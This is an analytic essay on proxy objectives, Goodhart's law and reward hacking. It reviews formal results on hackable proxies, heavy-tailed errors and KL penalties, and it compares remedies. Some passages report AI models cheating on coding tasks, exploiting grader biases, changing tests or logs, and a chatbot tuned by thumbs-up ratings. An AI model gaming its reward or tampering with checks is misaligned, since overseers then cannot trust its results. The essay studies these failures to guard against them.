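Employers have the same problem with people. Suppose the ten units are a teacher's working hours, the measured good is exam results, and the teacher cares about both goods as much as the school does. On a flat salary she divides her time evenly, for a value of 4.47. If the school adds a bonus worth 0.1 to her for each hour spent on exam results, she spends about 7 hours on them and 3 on the other good, and the value falls to 4.38. With a bonus of 0.3, the split is about 8.9 and 1.1, and the value falls to 4.04. The flat salary is better only because she would do the unmeasured work anyway. If she would do nothing without a bonus, even a bonus that led her to spend all ten hours on exam results would be an improvement.

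Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that economists have long studied contracts that omit terms, whether by mistake, because the terms would be hard to enforce, or because nobody wanted to pay to write them. Designers of objectives leave things out for much the same reasons.

### A proxy that can't be hacked

Some incomplete proxies are safe. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if improving the score can never make the true result worse, meaning that the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. A proxy can still be unhackable if either measure ranks two policies equally.

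Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom leaves out the kitchen but is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. Roughly, a designer can leave things out as long as they together matter no more than any single thing she included.

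The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, six days in ten, and another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic five days in ten. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, with 0.6 points a day against 0.5, even though the first cleans 0.6 rooms a day and the second cleans 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it ranks all policies the same and is therefore useless. This holds even among policies that score nearly the maximum.

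With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem on this point. The counts of how often each policy takes each action must not all lie on a line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or score them equally.

Nearly every proxy in use is therefore hackable, including the ones that work well, so the definition is a poor guide to which proxies are dangerous. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues accept that it is arguably too strict. Under the definition, a proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would score badly on it but solve climate change, though nobody needs to worry about a robot learning that policy. Skalse and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in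 which optimising deliberately imperfect, hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in only five of nine settings.

### When more selection helps, does nothing or harms

To tell harmful proxies from harmless ones, we need to know how large their errors can get. Statisticians say heights have a light tail because extreme values are very rare, and nobody is ten times as tall as average. Wealth has a heavy tail, with some people thousands of times richer than average.

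El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a proxy score as the true quality plus an error, and ask what happens to quality when only the top-scoring options are kept and their share of all options shrinks. The error is independent of quality in every row of this table except the last.

| True quality | Error in the proxy | Effect of ever stricter selection |
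|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Quality keeps rising |
| Between fixed limits | Exponential, a lighter tail than a power law | Quality rises, then levels off |
| Between fixed limits | Power law, a heavy tail | Quality rises, then falls back to the average of the unselected options |
| Power law, with a heavier tail than the error | Power law | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |
| Can be bad without limit | Power law, with the heaviest tail for the worst options | Quality falls without limit |

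When quality and error follow the same bell curve, on average half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, however strict the selection. But if only the error has a heavy tail, an extremely high score almost always comes from a very large error, so the quality of the top scorers is close to average.

Even a proxy that correlates highly with quality can be unreliable for picking out the few best options. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 shouldn't be used to select fewer than about the top half of the options. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors followed a bell curve, 0.9 would be enough however few options were selected.

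El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender system whose users drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designer knows what the users want but badly underestimates how easily they drift. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the designer's measure correlated at 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The system with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best candidate had a true score of 56,539. They don't regard this as strong evidence about real recommenders, but the simulation does show how a feedback loop can produce heavy-tailed errors, which a test on a fixed dataset would miss.

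In practice, errors are seldom independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that they are. When both are normally distributed, selecting on the proxy still improves quality, provided quality varies more than the error does. They also construct a case in which big errors tend to go with poor quality, and strict selection drives quality to its minimum. This happens faster when the error has a lighter tail, so heavier tails are not always worse.

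Heavy tails could also defeat the usual safeguard in RLHF, a penalty on KL distance from the original model. Suppose a fault in the reward model gives one answer in a million a reward of a million points, and the others get about zero. The average reward is 1. If training raises the share of that answer to one in 10,000, the average reward rises to 100, but the KL distance is only about 0.0004 and practically every answer is the same as before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors a policy can get arbitrarily high reward at almost no KL distance while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the results.

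Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models. The smaller one's scores for random strings of text seemed light-tailed. So did the larger one's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model, though its scores for random strings were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings that the larger model would score highly, but found only small gains, on strings that a language model would almost never write. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the independence assumption probably fails for them too. The reward-model curve in the earlier best-of-n experiments eventually turned down, which light-tailed, independent errors can't explain.

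Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think that because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can work out the tail of the error or find the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. They are right that the breaking point is hard to predict, but this doesn't show that harm is the default, which depends on tails that, by their own account, nobody knows. A developer who can't predict the breaking point may also still notice when optimisation passes it, if she has a better measure to check.

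### Whether more capable systems make it worse

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a fixed objective becomes dangerous because the system pursuing it is competent. An untrained robot that moves at random falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to achieve that objective. Very few arrangements of the world are good for people.

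Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that an objective must contain to be safe for a highly capable agent:

bits needed ≥ d / p

Here p is the chance that such an agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for the outcome where that chance is highest. The value of d is larger when arbitrary objectives lead to worse results. If an acceptable result is worth 0.5 and an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, d is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective then needs 2.3 billion bits. A rater's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, and InstructGPT's contractors made at most about 1.2 million such choices.

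The weak point is the assumption that outcomes are unrelated, so that learning that one is terrible reveals nothing about any other. People and trained models both generalise much better than that. Marklund and colleagues reply that grouping similar outcomes needn't help, since similar outcomes are probably either all within reach or all out of reach. That is plausible for small variations but less so for broad categories such as "everyone is alive". Language models also learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of information about preferences that would count towards the total.

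*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* offers a less formal argument, which it calls the proxy compression hypothesis. A single score compresses many things people care about, so very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a made-up one, can get the same score. A more capable model is better at finding the output that is easier to produce. The survey describes a progression from padding answers, to inventing the reasoning behind them, to exploiting a grader's biases, and finally to changing the tests or logs.

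The measured cases only partly support this. More capable models generally cheated more on impossible coding tasks, but two later Claude models cheated less than an older one. In the toy boat race, a much larger model that hadn't trained on the game did better than the small models that had. Greater capability makes more exploits available, but whether a system uses them also depends on its training.

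### Whether there is a right number to approximate

So far, proxies have caused trouble because they differ from the true goal. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person knows how much she values everything, and her only difficulty is that she can't write it all down. On this view, a longer and better list of what she values is always progress.

Maier and colleagues doubt that the true goal exists in that form. People disagree about what counts as truthful or ethical, and in experiments even one person's choices are inconsistent in ways that no single scale of value can fit. If they are right, the gap between proxy and goal has no definite size, because it depends partly on whose judgments, or which of one person's judgments, we count.

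The objection has less force in the medical case, which was an ordinary measurement error. Nobody needed a theory of value to see that, of two patients with the same score, the one with more illnesses had the stronger claim. The objection has more force with feeds and chatbots, because someone may want to keep scrolling and also want to stop, and some users value the reassurance that others find irritating. A more accurate survey won't settle which of these wishes should take priority.

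Another view is that the mistake is scoring outcomes at all. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score results from those that score the actions themselves, for instance by how closely they imitate what a person would do. Making the tests read-only is a small step toward the second kind, since it rules out an action whatever its effect on the score. But imitation can't reward a system for curing a disease by a method that no person knows.

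Skalse and colleagues raise a related worry about narrow tasks. A reward for washing dishes doesn't account for the rest of the house, so it is hackable when judged by everything the owner cares about. They suggest using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before relying on it.

### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it requires | Measured result |
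|---|---|---|
| Change the label | A better outcome that someone already records | In the medical case, the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84 per cent |
| Add signals | Surveys or quality ratings, and sensible weights | After Facebook dropped anger and adjusted other weights, users saw less misinformation and were just as active |
| Limit optimisation pressure | Some way to tell when to stop | Quality peaked and then fell in experiments where a larger model stood in for people |
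| Restrict what the system can do | Control over its surroundings | Hiding tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but models also did worse on the original tasks |
| Keep a held-out measure | Slow, expert judgments that never enter training | Maintainers' reviews put models 24 points lower than the tests did |
| Let people block a release | Reviewers with authority, and a company willing to wait | None in these cases |

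Changing the label has the clearest result, and it took little extra work because the inputs and training method stayed the same. It was possible only because a better label was available, whereas nobody has a record of how helpful large numbers of chatbot answers turned out to be.

Adding a signal can backfire, as the thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o may have done by diluting the main one.

Most of the other remedies depend on a held-out measure, although it doesn't improve a system by itself. A developer needs it to choose the weights, decide when to stop, and find out whether a new label is better. The held-out score can easily become another target, and lose its value as a check, if she keeps adjusting the system until the score looks good.

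The evidence for letting people block a release on their own judgment is the weakest. In April 2025 some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was off, but the company launched anyway because the numbers looked good. A veto would have helped in that case, but one case doesn't show how many good releases a veto would have delayed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have theoretical results on two of these remedies. If a robot could leave every feature outside its objective unchanged, any gain on a suitable proxy would be a real gain, but it is hard to tell a robot to protect things that nobody has listed. They also show that a person can keep making progress by updating the proxy, each time choosing the features that matter most to her then. This requires that the robot not waste resources, change the world faster than she can react, or stop her from changing its objective.

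In the ten-unit example, someone who starts at 2 to 8 and checks after each unit moves can stop at the best point, 5 to 5. If she checks only after seven units have moved, the split is 9 to 1 and she has already lost more than she gained.

### When a crude proxy is better than none

Whether a biased proxy is worth using depends on the alternative. Cost was a biased label, but the 3 per cent of patients it ranked highest had 10.5 per cent of the active chronic conditions, compared with about 3 per cent for patients chosen at random. The number of chronic conditions was a better label, but a hospital with only billing records would have been right to use cost, ideally with some allowance for patients who see doctors less.

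A crude proxy can also help when it is optimised only lightly, as in the example with three possible answers, where choosing the best of four improved quality. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this that they call Goldilocks' law. However little information a designer can supply about her preferences, optimising some proxy by some limited amount is better than acting with no information, as long as the uninformed options differ in how good they are. The theorem guarantees that a right amount exists, but the designer still has to find it, and she can't tell from the proxy's score when she has gone past it.
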